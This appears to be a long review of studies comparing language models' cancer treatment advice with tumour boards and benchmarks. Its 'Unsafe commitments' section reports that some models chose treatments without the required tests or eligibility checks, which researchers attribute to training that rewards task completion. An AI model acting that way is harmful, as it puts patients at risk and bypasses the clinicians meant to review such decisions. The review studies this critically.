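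On all 21 attempts at case 5, Llama recommended chemotherapy, then surgery, then radiotherapy, but 20 of the 21 boards had recommended something else. Repeated answers from one model differ only through chance in the software, whereas boards have different members, equipment and habits. A clinician who saw only Llama's answers could easily mistake their consistency for evidence that the choice was clear.

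Most of the gap between the models, whose agreement with the boards ranged from 20% to 60%, came from the level of detail in the scoring. When Li and colleagues grouped the models' answers in the same way as the boards' recommendations, all four models matched the boards' most common choice in three of the five cases, though not the same three.

The models' second choices were sometimes worse than their first. When asked for the best alternative in case 4, Claude, DeepSeek and o1 nearly always suggested observation, although the tumour was already interfering with the man's digestion. Li and colleagues call this suggestion clearly inaccurate. In case 5, DeepSeek suggested amputation as the alternative in 18 of 21 answers. The German guideline allows amputation only after doctors have explored every way of saving the limb.

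### The limit on agreement

Li and colleagues point out that there may be no single correct answer to compare a model with. It is still possible to calculate the highest score a model could get. Suppose a share p₁ of all boards would choose the first option for a patient, p₂ the second, and so on. The chance that two boards picked at random choose the same option is about

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

A system that always names the commonest option agrees with a randomly picked board with a probability equal to the largest of these shares.

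In sarcoma case 3, Li and colleagues sorted the boards' recommendations into five groups:

| Recommendation | Boards |
|---|---|
| Surgery and radiotherapy | 8 |
| Surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy | 5 |
| Surgery and chemotherapy | 4 |
| Surgery alone | 3 |
| Chemotherapy alone | 1 |

The sum of the squared shares is (64 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 1) / 441, or 26.1%. This is slightly too high, because it includes the chance of picking the same board twice. To compare two different boards, each board in a group of eight has seven others to agree with, each in a group of five has four, and so on:

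(8×7 + 5×4 + 4×3 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (21×20) = 94/420 = 22.4%

A system that always answered "surgery and radiotherapy" would agree with 8 of the 21 boards, or 38.1%. No system could expect to agree more often with a randomly chosen board on this case, because fewer boards chose each of the other answers, and alternating between answers would give a weighted average of their agreement rates. If the best treatment for this man were the treatment chosen by a single board, a system that recommended it would agree with 4.8% of the boards.

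The system that names the most common option also agrees with boards more often than they agree with each other (38.1% versus 22.4%). This doesn't require better judgement, only information about which option is most popular. The same happens whenever boards disagree, because boards that choose less common options lower the average agreement between boards, while the system always names the most common one. So if an AI agrees with a board more often than a second board does, that alone does not show that the AI is better than the second board.

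For the grouped recommendations, two different boards would agree 29.5% of the time in case 1, 46.7% in case 2, 43.3% in case 4 and 13.8% in case 5. Across all five cases, the average is 31%, and no system could agree with the boards more than 48% of the time.

On the detailed plans, Claude's answers agreed with 32 of the boards' 105 recommendations, or 30.5%, which is close to the maximum possible of 34.3%. The published counts imply that two boards agreed on a detailed plan only 17% to 20% of the time, so Claude agreed with the average board more often than another board would have. The main answers of the other three models agreed with 12% to 18% of the boards' recommendations, which is about as often as another board would have, or somewhat less.

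This is not strong evidence for Claude. It recommended the same plan, radiotherapy followed by surgery, in each of the first three cases. Thirteen boards had recommended that plan in case 2 and seven in case 3, but none had in case 1. With only five cases, a model can do well because the plan it recommends most often happens to be one that many boards chose.

The limit applies to agreement with a board picked at random. A system that has learned one board's habits can agree with that board more often, as the breast cancer system trained on its own board's decisions did. It would then agree with other boards about as often as that board does. The limit is lower where boards disagree more, so a system's score can fall from one group of patients to the next even if its advice is equally good for both.

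### Lung cancer in the Netherlands

Boards disagree about common cancers as well as rare ones like sarcoma. In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations* (2020), Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues had 11 Dutch boards review the same ten patients with stage IIIA lung cancer, which is locally advanced but has not spread to distant organs. The researchers chose patients whose stage or treatment was open to debate. The boards discussed them one or two at a time in their weekly meetings, with the same reports and images.

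The researchers sorted the recommendations into four categories: surgery, treatment to shrink the tumour before possible surgery, chemotherapy with radiotherapy instead of surgery, and anything else. Two boards judging the same patient agreed 57.3% of the time. In the published counts, 80 of the 110 recommendations matched the most common choice for the patient, so no system could have agreed with more than 72.7% of them. A program that recommended surgery for all ten patients would have agreed with 61.8%, slightly more than another board would have.

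The paper reports a kappa of 0.43 for treatment. This version of kappa assumes that each of the four categories is equally likely by chance, but the boards recommended surgery far more often than anything else. Calculating chance agreement from how often the boards used each category raises it from 25% to 45% and lowers kappa to about 0.22.

The boards disagreed about the stage of the cancer as well as its treatment. Two boards assigned the same overall stage only 63.5% of the time, although they saw the same scans. They differed most over whether the tumour had grown into neighbouring structures and which lymph nodes it had reached. For one man of 77, four boards decided on stage I, five on stage II and two on stage IIIA, the stage his operation had shown. Nine of the 11 still recommended surgery, so boards that disagreed about the stage sometimes agreed on the treatment.

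A written case summary can hide this kind of disagreement. If the summary gives the stage as a fact, the language model doesn't have to interpret the scans, and its agreement with the board covers only the decisions that follow staging.

The Dutch figures may exaggerate how differently the patients would have been treated. In 83 of the 108 new reviews the boards asked for more tests, and the results might have made their plans more similar. Hoeijmakers and colleagues also warn that the ten patients do not represent everyone with stage IIIA disease. But they thought some boards' proposals would have denied three of the patients the best treatment, and they suggest getting a second board's opinion when there is little evidence.

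### Molecular tumour boards

Some hospitals have a separate molecular tumour board, which looks for drugs that match the genetic alterations in a patient's tumour. These boards provide the clearest comparison between cases with strong evidence and cases with weak evidence.

*Multidisciplinary tumour board* (ESMO Daily Reporter, 2021) describes a study in Japan in which the molecular boards of 12 leading hospitals each made recommendations for the same 50 simulated cases. Of the 600 recommendations, 62% agreed with those of a central committee. Agreement was 88% to 100% for alterations with the strongest evidence, but only 18% to 30% for those whose matching treatment was still under investigation. It was 100% in colorectal cancer and 11% in cervical cancer. Individual boards' agreement with the committee ranged from 48% to 86%.

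*A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software* reports that physicians from the participating hospitals had helped write the committee's recommendations, but the hospitals' own boards still often departed from those recommendations. It also notes that a single board sometimes gave different recommendations for similar test results. So even without AI, agreement among specialists falls sharply when the evidence is weak.

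These percentages measure how often boards agreed with a committee, which can differ from how often they agreed with each other. For mutations in the gene TP53, only 16% of recommendations matched the committee's. If all the other recommendations had been for no matched drug, two boards would still have agreed with each other about 73% of the time (0.16² + 0.84²), even though most boards disagreed with the committee.

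The same Japanese programme later tested an AI system. In *A Learning Program for Treatment Recommendations by Molecular Tumor Boards*, 47 participants reviewed 50 simulated cases to test whether sharing recommendations for treatments with weak evidence would make their advice more uniform. Physician's Weekly reports that the learning programme improved the quality of the recommendations and that the AI system had higher agreement than the boards. The system is therefore a good guide to the committee's view. Whether that view was right cannot be determined from this study, because simulated patients have no outcomes.

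Two German boards, in Heidelberg and Berlin, independently reviewed the same 40 real patients, who had no standard treatment left but still had an ECOG score of 0 or 1. In most cases the boards had about 300 molecular changes to interpret. *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* reports an average overlap of 66% between their treatment options, measured by the overlap coefficient. This divides the number of shared options by the length of the shorter list, so if one board lists two drugs and the other lists the same two plus a third, the overlap is 100%. The boards agreed less when the evidence came only from laboratory work. Only one of the 25 drug combinations they recommended was identical.

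Patients who received a treatment that both boards had recommended lived longer than those who received one that only one board, or neither, had recommended. This is weak evidence that agreement between boards indicates good advice, because only four of the 22 patients who started a recommended treatment were following advice from one board alone. The researchers also note that patients with well-understood alterations are more likely to get the same advice from both boards and more likely to have a drug that works.

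Molecular boards sometimes agree more than this. Koopman, Groen and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter comparison of Molecular Tumor Boards in the Netherlands*, found 86% agreement among eight boards on ten rare or complex genetic profiles. Agreement was much easier to reach because those boards only had to choose which alteration to target and, according to the German paper, the patients had an average of only 2.6 alterations each.

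### BEACON

No published study has compared current language models with several boards across a wide range of cancers. BEACON, a study sponsored by the Paris public hospital group, is designed to do so. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, a copy of the study's registry entry, describes 100 invented cases, 20 each for breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynaecological cancers. Two independent boards, from a total of eight, judge each case. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, receive the same information and answer five times each.

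The researchers split each recommendation into five parts: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drugs, and further tests. Two recommendations score 2 on a part if they include the same options, 1 if they share at least one, and 0 if they share none. For the main result, the researchers will compare each model's average score against each board with the two boards' score against each other. If the boards differ on any part, the researchers label it "equipoise" and an independent panel reviews it without knowing which recommendations came from a model. A second main measure is the number of recommendations that could cause serious harm.

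TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* reproduces an earlier version of the entry, from August 2026, which compared the models with the consensus of the two boards. Each board had helped form that consensus, so a board's agreement with it was not a fair human score. The current version fixes this by scoring people and models under the same rule.

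The scoring still favours long lists, because a model that selects many drugs is more likely to share at least one with the board. The August version also excluded cases with incomplete information and questions that current guidelines could not resolve. If those exclusions still apply, BEACON will provide little evidence about patients who are complex for either reason.

Two boards per case are enough to estimate how often boards agree, but they give only a range for how popular the most common option is. If two boards choose exactly the same option with probability A, the limit for any system lies between A and the square root of A. The upper bound holds because A is the sum of the squares of all the options' shares, which cannot be less than the square of the largest share. In the Dutch lung study, A was 57.3%, which puts the limit between 57.3% and 75.7%. The actual limit was 72.7%.

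BEACON began in May 2026 and has no results yet. On 7 October 2026, Tundra Space listed it as still recruiting, with completion due on 31 March 2027.

### When doctors and patients do not follow the board

A patient's own doctors may also depart from the board's recommendation. *Translation of oncology multidisciplinary team meeting (MDM) recommendations into clinical practice* (Vinod, Wellege and colleagues, 2021) reports on 771 patients from nine boards at an Australian hospital, followed for up to a year. Doctors carried out the recommendation fully for 79.4% of patients, partly for 12.8% and not at all for 7.8%. The share of patients whose recommendation was carried out at least partly ranged from 84.5% for the lung cancer board to 97.6% for the breast cancer board.

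Published rates of how often doctors carry out board recommendations vary partly because researchers treat patients lost to follow-up differently. Vinod and colleagues left out patients whose later treatment they could not trace. In *Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer*, doctors carried out 81.0% of 725 recommendations, but most of the rest were for patients whose later treatment was unknown, and the rate would be about 91% without them. For gastrointestinal cancers, *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations* reports that 64% were fully implemented, or about 76% after the same exclusion. *Adherence to interdisciplinary tumor board recommendations* found an average above 90% at two German centres over four years.

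The patient's decision accounted for 17 of the 60 Australian cases in which doctors carried out none of the recommendation, more than any other known reason. *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* (Hollunder, Herrlinger and colleagues, 2018) covered 3,815 cases in Bonn. Of the departures from board decisions, 36.5% were due to the patient's wishes, 26% to the patient's death, and 24.1% to a doctor changing the plan because of other illnesses or side effects. In the gastrointestinal study, other illnesses were the most common reason, at 21%, ahead of the patient's wishes at 16%.

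Whether doctors depart from the board more often in frail patients is less certain. In the Australian study by Vinod and colleagues, older patients and those with several serious illnesses were less likely to receive what the board had recommended, but neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment for cancer type and other factors. Patients aged 80 or over had about a third of the adjusted odds of patients under 50, but the confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 1.21, so the study cannot rule out a large effect of age. It recorded performance status for little more than half of its patients. The lung cancer study found an association between ECOG score and whether the board's recommendation was implemented, but implementation did not fall steadily as the score got worse.

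The type of treatment made a clearer difference. In the gastrointestinal study, doctors followed 86% of recommendations for surgery but fully carried out only 54% of those for chemotherapy, which they can adjust or stop over several months. When the board advised against treating the tumour, doctors departed from that advice for only 1% of patients. In *Determinants Affecting the Clinical Implementation of a Molecularly Informed Molecular Tumor Board*, only 44 of 139 patients (31.7%) received the drug the molecular board recommended. *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma* found that doctors carried out roughly a third of recommendations to join a clinical trial.

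These departures affect comparisons with AI. Suppose a board recommends chemotherapy for a man with poor kidney function, an AI recommends against it, and his oncologist later withholds it because it would be too dangerous. A study that compares the AI's advice with the board's minutes would record a disagreement, while one that compares it with the treatment he received, as Yao and colleagues' study of Watson did, would record a match.

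Patients who receive the treatment their board recommended also tend to live longer. In *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations and Its Association with Survival*, median survival was 78 months for 406 colorectal cancer patients whose treatment followed the recommendation and 65 months for 52 whose treatment did not. The association remained after adjustment for stage and performance status. But patients who decline a treatment or become too ill for it may differ in ways those two measures don't capture, so the gap does not show how long the 52 would have lived if their treatment had followed the recommendation.

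## Benchmarks that control the question and the information

A hospital cohort can show that agreement is lower in frail patients, but it can't easily show why, because frail patients differ from fit ones in other ways too. A benchmark gives every AI system the same fixed set of written cases and has an answer key. Researchers can change one thing, such as the wording of the question or a single fact about the patient, and see whether the answers change. If nothing else differs, any effect beyond random variation must come from that change.

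The drawback of this control is that nobody can examine a patient who exists only as text, or ask him whether he would accept chemotherapy. Whoever wrote the text has also already decided which facts matter, which is much of the work of assessing a complex case.

Many benchmarks don't use this advantage. They compare groups of questions that may differ in several ways at once, as groups of patients do.

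### Choosing a pathway and asking for information

The largest of these comparisons is the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. It contains 2,005 decisions, 1,586 from American cancer guidelines and 419 from published case reports of colorectal cancer. The researchers tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A rule-based program, not a language model, marked each answer correct, partial or incorrect.

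None of the nine models gave a fully correct answer to 567 of the guideline questions (36%) or 278 of the case-report questions (66%). Individual models scored much lower than the nine combined, because a question counted as solved if any one model answered it correctly. The best model on the guideline questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 37% correctly.

These figures depend heavily on how the program separated partial from correct answers. All nine models received partial credit on 481 of the 845 unsolved questions. Two oncologists checked a sample of the verdicts. One thought 2.7% of the partial answers they saw deserved full marks, and the other thought 9.0% did. If such mistakes were spread at random, between 22% and 57% of the 481 questions would have at least one answer deserving full marks. The true share is probably lower, because most answers to the unsolved questions contained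 very little of what the program checked for. The oncologists also disagreed with 5% and 15% of the "correct" verdicts, so some questions counted as solved may not be.

The guideline questions fall into five main types:

| What the model has to do | Questions | Solved by no model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide between treatments that the guideline permits | 920 | 21.7% | 49.7% |
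| Ask for a missing fact | 348 | 47.4% | 24.1% |
| Ask for evidence that would settle which pathway applies | 69 | 34.8% | 44.8% |
| Move the patient to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 77.2% | 14.0% |
| Choose the right pathway at the start | 110 | 64.5% | 19.1% |

The last two types were the hardest. For example, a woman whose breast cancer has spread to her brain needs the section on brain metastases, even if her doctors have been following the one on drug treatment. A man with liver cancer and cirrhosis might need surgery, a transplant or drugs, and his doctors have to choose among these before they compare drugs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can reason within a pathway but have trouble recognising which pathway applies.

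Another explanation is that most of the models nearly always asked for more information. The paper describes the 920 questions in the first row as choices between treatments, but also counts them among the 84% of guideline questions that require more information before anyone acts. Judging by the scores, the second description seems closer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 457 of the 920 correctly, yet it was one of seven models that committed to an action on at most 9% of questions, or about 180 in the whole benchmark. Most of its correct answers must therefore have been requests for information.

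A model with that habit will do fairly well on the first three types and badly on the last two, which require it to send the patient somewhere. GPT-5.5, one of the two models most willing to act, scored best on both of the last two types but still got fewer than one in five right, so caution can explain only part of the failure.

#### Unsafe commitments

Willingness to act also led to errors. The researchers counted how often a model acted when the guideline required more information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible for it. GPT-5.5 made one of these errors on 20.6% of guideline questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. In a clinic, the system should have escalated such cases instead of acting.

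Acting more often did not raise the two models' overall scores on the guideline questions, where GPT-5.5 came sixth and Gemini 3.1 last. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 104 of these errors and its successor, Gemini 3.1, made 331, while requests for further evidence fell from 155 to 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for completing tasks. That is plausible, but companies change many things between versions, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

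Some of the commitments may also be less dangerous than the label "unsafe" suggests. After surgery for stage III colon cancer, the guideline permits two similar chemotherapy combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX. If the answer key requires the model to ask whether the patient can tolerate oxaliplatin, a model that picks one of the two without asking could get the same label as one that recommends a drug without the necessary mutation test.

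#### The right step, named but not chosen

In 3.1% to 9.1% of questions, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but gave a different final answer. This was most common in the cautious models. Typically, a model listed the right treatment among two or three acceptable ones and then asked for more information, or identified the mutation that should determine the treatment but still left several options open.

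Zhang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. But mentioning the right treatment is weak evidence that a model can identify it as right, since a model that lists every reasonable option will usually include the correct one. The finding still matters for studies that score only the final recommendation. A clinician who reads the whole answer might find the right option in it, but would still have to recognise it.

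### Case reports as an answer key

The 66% failure rate on the colorectal cases is much harder to interpret than the guideline result. The answer key is the treatment that each patient's own doctors gave, and doctors tend to publish unusual cases. The researchers also searched for reports of metastatic, advanced or recurrent disease, in which standard treatment had often already failed. A model may therefore be marked wrong for recommending the standard next treatment, even if that treatment would be right for most similar patients.

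The scoring was also fairly strict. An answer counted as correct only if it shared most of its drugs with the published treatment, had the same aim and contained nothing that the answer key ruled out. If the doctors gave FOLFOX with bevacizumab and the model recommended FOLFOX with cetuximab, the recommendation would get partial credit at best. Choosing cetuximab could be a serious mistake if the patient's tumour has a RAS mutation, which makes the drug ineffective, or a reasonable alternative if it does not.

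Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these questions test whether a model reproduces a particular decision. But they suggest that a model that does better on the case reports than on the guidelines has something like an experienced doctor's ability to depart from guidelines when the patient requires it. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody showed that the unusual treatments were better than the standard ones, and some of the reports could have been in a model's training data.

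The answer key for the case reports has also been checked less. Two other oncologists reviewed the answers to 80 questions that the models failed to solve and agreed that only two of the answers were wrong. This is reassuring about the guideline questions, but only three of the 80 came from the case reports, which make up a third of all the unsolved questions.

### OpenTumorBoard and its automated judge

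In *OpenTumorBoard*, Li and colleagues compared models' conclusions with those of real tumour boards. They split 611 recorded cases into training, validation and test sets, with 184 in the test set. Each of 14 models received a patient's summary and the slides from the meeting, then wrote an imaginary discussion between specialists, ending with a short conclusion. Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the boards' conclusions best, with an average score of 2.78 out of 5.

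The judge was another language model, Qwen3.8-27B. A score of 3 means that the conclusion keeps the board's overall plan but gets a substantial part of it wrong, and a 2 means that the patient's care would take a meaningfully different course. The best model's average was slightly below 3.

The judge's instructions give a model no credit for improving on the board's plan, because they describe any decision that the board did not make as "an alteration, not added value". A recommendation with a minor addition that fits the board's plan can still score 4, but a major addition lowers the score further, even if it would help the patient. Under these instructions, the model that suggested the follow-up examination adopted by the head and neck board would have lost a point for it.

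The score therefore measures how closely a plan matches one board's recommendation more than how good the plan is. A second board would also lose points, probably many in sarcoma, given how widely the 21 boards in the ring trial disagreed. Li and colleagues do not report how a second board would score, so it is unclear how far 2.78 is from human performance.

The researchers also trained a small model on the recorded meetings and then rewarded it for conclusions that resembled the board's. Its score rose from 1.58 to 1.86. This shows that a model can learn to sound more like a board, but not that its plans became safer. Models that wrote longer discussions tended to score higher, although this may be because stronger models write more.

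Nobody has yet compared this judge's scores with those of clinicians. Three doctors checked 15 cases and rated every summary and extracted conclusion highly, which supports the answer key but not the judge's scoring.

In a second test, nine models answered individual questions that specialists had faced in the meetings. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3.43 out of 5 for matching the specialist's answer. The judge found unsupported claims in 11.8% of this model's answers overall, but in 31.5% of those about clinical trials and 23.5% of those about published evidence. Part of that increase may come from the judge's rule, which treats a claim as unsupported if it appears in neither the case nor the specialist's answer. Under this rule, a correct citation of a trial the specialist had not mentioned could count as unsupported.

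### Separate criteria, tools and wording

A benchmark can also give a plan partial credit. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, a language model wrote 1,147 criteria for 72 real patients from a clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. Unlike the tested systems, this model had access to the decisions of the patients' doctors. It could also look up guidelines and acceptable alternatives. Each criterion was worth between −10 and +10 points. If a plan meets criteria worth 12 of a possible 20 points but includes something harmful worth −4, it scores (12 − 4) / 20 = 0.4.

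The best score was 0.594, from Claude Opus 4.8 working with helper agents it created and a separate fact-checking agent. Access to web and literature searches helped some models but made others worse, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest model in the study. Added information appeared more helpful in HemaGuide's ablation, but HemaGuide's developers had chosen suitable material for each kind of case, whereas these models had to find and interpret it themselves.

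The average scores were 0.545 for stage I, 0.481 for stage II, 0.441 for stage III and 0.534 for stage IV. This resembles the Korean Watson study, in which agreement was lowest at stage III. But each group had only 18 patients, and the difference between stages I and III is about as large as its standard error.

An oncologist also spent nearly 16 hours checking ten plans from a system near the top of the ranking and found 75 errors. Of these, 27 were wrong or missing recommendations. Another 17 were correct recommendations with incorrect reasons, which would have counted as successes in a comparison with a board's decision.

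Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the scoring criteria and was also one of the models tested, and nobody checked its criteria against a set written by doctors. The study also did not score doctors' own plans in the same way, so there is no human score to compare with 0.594.

#### The same patient, asked about differently

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the wording of the question. Their study, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, includes 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. It covers their care from the first tests to follow-up, using only the information available at each point. Specialists designed templates for the evaluation criteria, and a model helped fill in each patient's details.

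The researchers gave 30 models three versions of the question, keeping the patient's records and the criteria the same. In the broad version, they asked for the patient's current status and the next step. In the focused version, they named the task, such as working out the stage. In the detailed version, they also listed what the answer should cover.

All 30 models scored lower for decision quality with the broad question than with the focused one, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. In one case, the answer to the broad question left out the biopsy, the search for metastases and routine blood tests, all of which the answer to the focused question included. Because only the wording changed, missing knowledge or missing patient data can't explain the difference.

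The comparison somewhat disadvantages answers to the broad question, because the criteria describe a good answer to the focused one. An answer could lose points for addressing a different part of the patient's care. But boards often need help with the broad question, and researchers who ask only whether to give radiotherapy have already narrowed the problem for the model.

Adding detail to the question raised decision scores in 28 of the 30 models, but the median gain across all 30 was only 2.2 points. With the added detail, 28 models also made more claims that the records did not support, and 19 scored lower on safety. For example, when prompted to grade a patient's side effects, one model presented an unconfirmed inflammation of the oesophagus as fact and recommended interrupting radiotherapy.

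The type of mistake also depended on the task. In staging, the models got 48.2% of the decision criteria wrong and left out 3.1%, whereas when recommending treatment they got 3.2% wrong and left out 19.3%. A longer checklist might reduce omissions, but it can't make a model apply the staging rules correctly. Most tumour board studies give the stage in the case summary, so they don't test staging, which was the hardest task here.

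High average scores can also hide safety failures in individual cases. The model Qwen3.5-35B averaged 93.6 out of 100 for safety in its treatment recommendations but failed at least one safety criterion in 36.2% of cases.

Here the researchers tested their automated judge by having three clinicians apply the same criteria to 108 answers. The judge agreed with the clinicians 80.1% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other 84.0% of the time. Those percentages include agreement by chance, and the answers came from only 12 cases. Still, a judge seems more trustworthy when it checks one narrow requirement at a time. The result does not apply to OpenTumorBoard, where a different judge gives a single overall score.

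### Changing one fact about the patient

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a fact is to change that fact. Turk (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, with 224 tumour board cases and six models. A program altered one item in a patient's records, and a language model judged whether the recommendation changed in the direction Turk had specified beforehand. The judge gave 1 point for a correct change, half a point if the tested model acknowledged the new fact without acting on it, and 0 otherwise.

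| Change to the records | Altered cases | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier treatment has failed | 269 | 0.58–0.87 |
| A biomarker result is reversed | 129 | 0.33–0.52 |
| Biomarker results are deleted | 80 | 0.23–0.41 |
| The history of surgery is changed | 306 | 0.04–0.17 |

Grok 4.20 had the best overall average for responding to changes, at 0.473, but agreed least with the treatments a panel of oncologists had recommended. GPT-5 agreed most with the panel and came fourth for responding to changes. With only six models, this could easily be chance. But always answering "chemotherapy" scored high for agreement in the South Korean cohort, which shows that a model can agree with recommendations without responding to changes.

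The models responded best to a failed treatment. This suggests that when agreement falls in patients who have had several treatments, the reason is usually more complicated than a model failing to account for the last one. It is harder to choose the next treatment when several drugs have failed and there is little evidence to guide the choice than to recognise that one drug has stopped working.

The very low scores for surgery may partly reflect altered cases that made little sense. Three medical reviewers judged 29 of 49 sampled surgery changes to be incoherent. For example, the program could delete the entry for an operation but leave a scan report describing its results. A careful model might reasonably assume that the operation had happened and leave its advice unchanged, which would score zero. Turk reports that the models also did badly on the coherent changes, but the sample included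 only 20 of these.

The judge adds further uncertainty. Its agreement with the reviewers was barely better than chance (kappa 0.07) on the cases with deleted biomarkers, which come closest to testing what a model does when a result is missing.

No experiment of this kind appears to have changed only a patient's frailty or performance status, so the claim that models misjudge frailty still rests on cohort studies. Such an experiment would be harder than reversing a laboratory result, because signs of frailty appear throughout a patient's records. An ECOG score changed from 0 to 3, for example, would contradict a clinic note that still described the patient as cycling to his appointments.

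The benchmark would also need to control for changes in wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines studies that change a patient's gender in a case description and count how often the model's answer changes. Across 919 exam-style cases, harmless rewording changed the answers about as often as changing the gender did. If a model stops recommending chemotherapy after an edit that makes the patient frail, researchers would first have to check how often that happens when they only rephrase the case.

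## Who is right when they differ, and what clinicians do with the advice

To find out whether an AI system or a tumour board gives the better recommendation when they differ, some researchers have asked independent experts to grade both. Others have had clinicians make decisions with and without the AI's advice, or compared how long patients lived depending on whether their treatment matched the AI's recommendation.

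### Experts grade both recommendations

In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) had experts grade the decisions of a Croatian board and the recommendations of GPT-5-Thinking and DeepSeek-v3-r1 on 100 lung cancer cases. The models received the documents prepared for the board's meeting, without the patients' names or the board's conclusions. Some records were incomplete or out of order, and 38 patients did not yet have a confirmed stage.

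Two lung oncologists from other hospitals scored every recommendation from 1 to 5, with no label showing its source. They gave each model separate scores for its advice on scans, pathology tests and treatment, and another for overall usefulness, but gave the board a single overall grade. The board had made the first 50 decisions before its members knew about the comparison and the other 50 afterwards.

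| Mean score out of 5 | Before the board knew | After the board knew |
|---|---|---|
| Board, overall grade | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, average for scans, pathology and treatment | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, overall usefulness | 4.82 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek-v3-r1, average for scans, pathology and treatment | 4.56 | 4.54 |
| DeepSeek-v3-r1, overall usefulness | 4.18 | 4.16 |

The paper's main comparison is between each model's average across three scores and the board's overall grade, and GPT-5-Thinking scored significantly higher than the board in both halves. But its advice on further tests scored between 4.88 and 4.96, which raised its average. Overall usefulness is more comparable to the board's grade. Using that score, GPT-5-Thinking's lead in the second half shrinks from 0.45 to 0.16 points, and DeepSeek goes from slightly ahead of the board to slightly behind it. GPT-5-Thinking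 still leads by 0.68 points in the first half, so the choice of score does not explain the whole result.

The scores also show a ceiling effect. So many of the models' answers received a 5 that the scale could hardly separate a good answer from an excellent one. The board's grades were more spread out, but the two oncologists often disagreed on them. Before discussing their differences, they gave the board the same grade in only 30.7% of cases and differed by more than a point in another 30.7%. Their published averages for the board were 4.26 and 3.30, a gap larger than GPT-5-Thinking's lead, so two other graders might have produced quite a different result.

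The length of the answers may also have affected the grades. In the head and neck study, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the board's typical recommendation was 20 words long and one model's was 256. If the Croatian board wrote as briefly, its decisions could have lost marks for completeness, one of the criteria. Another was agreement with guidelines, so the board could also have lost marks for a sound but unexplained departure from them. Viculin and colleagues acknowledge that a model's checklist style may score well.

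The study also concludes that knowing about the comparison did not change the quality of the board's decisions. The average grade rose by 0.20, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The published confidence intervals imply a true change between a fall of 0.06 and a rise of 0.46, so the board may have improved by as much as GPT-5-Thinking's lead in the second half. The members knew that a comparison was taking place but did not see the models' advice.

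The study provides little evidence about frail patients, because performance status was recorded for only 43 patients, all with an ECOG score of 0 or 1. It does show how models can fail when data are missing or the patient has another illness. GPT-5-Thinking scored 2 or less for treatment or usefulness in three of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 16. In several of these, a model recommended intensive treatment before anyone had confirmed whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. In another, a model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot without discussing the risk. The researchers did not review the board's lowest-graded decisions in the same way, so it is unclear whether the models or the board made more serious mistakes.

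### Clinicians decide with and without advice

High grades for an AI's advice do not show what a board would do with it. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the ethics committee required the board, in Mainz, Germany, to decide before seeing the models' advice. The board could then change its recommendation only if a model had raised something the members had overlooked or misjudged. The two models, Gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop inside the hospital.

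The board changed its advice in one of the 17 cases, adding a follow-up examination for an incidental finding on a CT scan that Gemma had flagged. The researchers call this a substantial improvement, which seems fair, but no independent expert compared the two versions. The committee's rule also meant that any change had to be a correction. The study therefore cannot show how often the models would have led the board to choose a different treatment, or whether that would have been better for the patient.

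Individual members saw both more potential and more danger in the advice. They thought Gemma's advice could improve the board's decision in 28 of 93 ratings and harm the patient in 25. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 19 and 14 of 83. That model may have seemed safer partly because it gave definite advice less often. It made no clear treatment recommendation for seven patients, and for five it required a PET-CT scan before any further steps. The models sometimes missed earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents, and they seemed to have trouble when a patient had a second tumour.

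In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to choose radiation doses for the remaining sessions of patients partway through treatment for lung or liver cancer. The clinicians then saw the AI's recommendation and its predictions of tumour control and side effects, and could revise their choices. They changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer (57%) and 34 of 72 for liver cancer (47%), mostly towards the AI's advice.

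How much the clinicians relied on the AI depended on what they already believed about the treatment. Two of the nine clinicians in the lung cancer part made no changes after seeing the AI's advice. One of them wrote that several trials had found no benefit from raising the dose. In a liver cancer case, the same clinician lowered the dose per session from 7 gray to 4 after the AI recommended 4.2.

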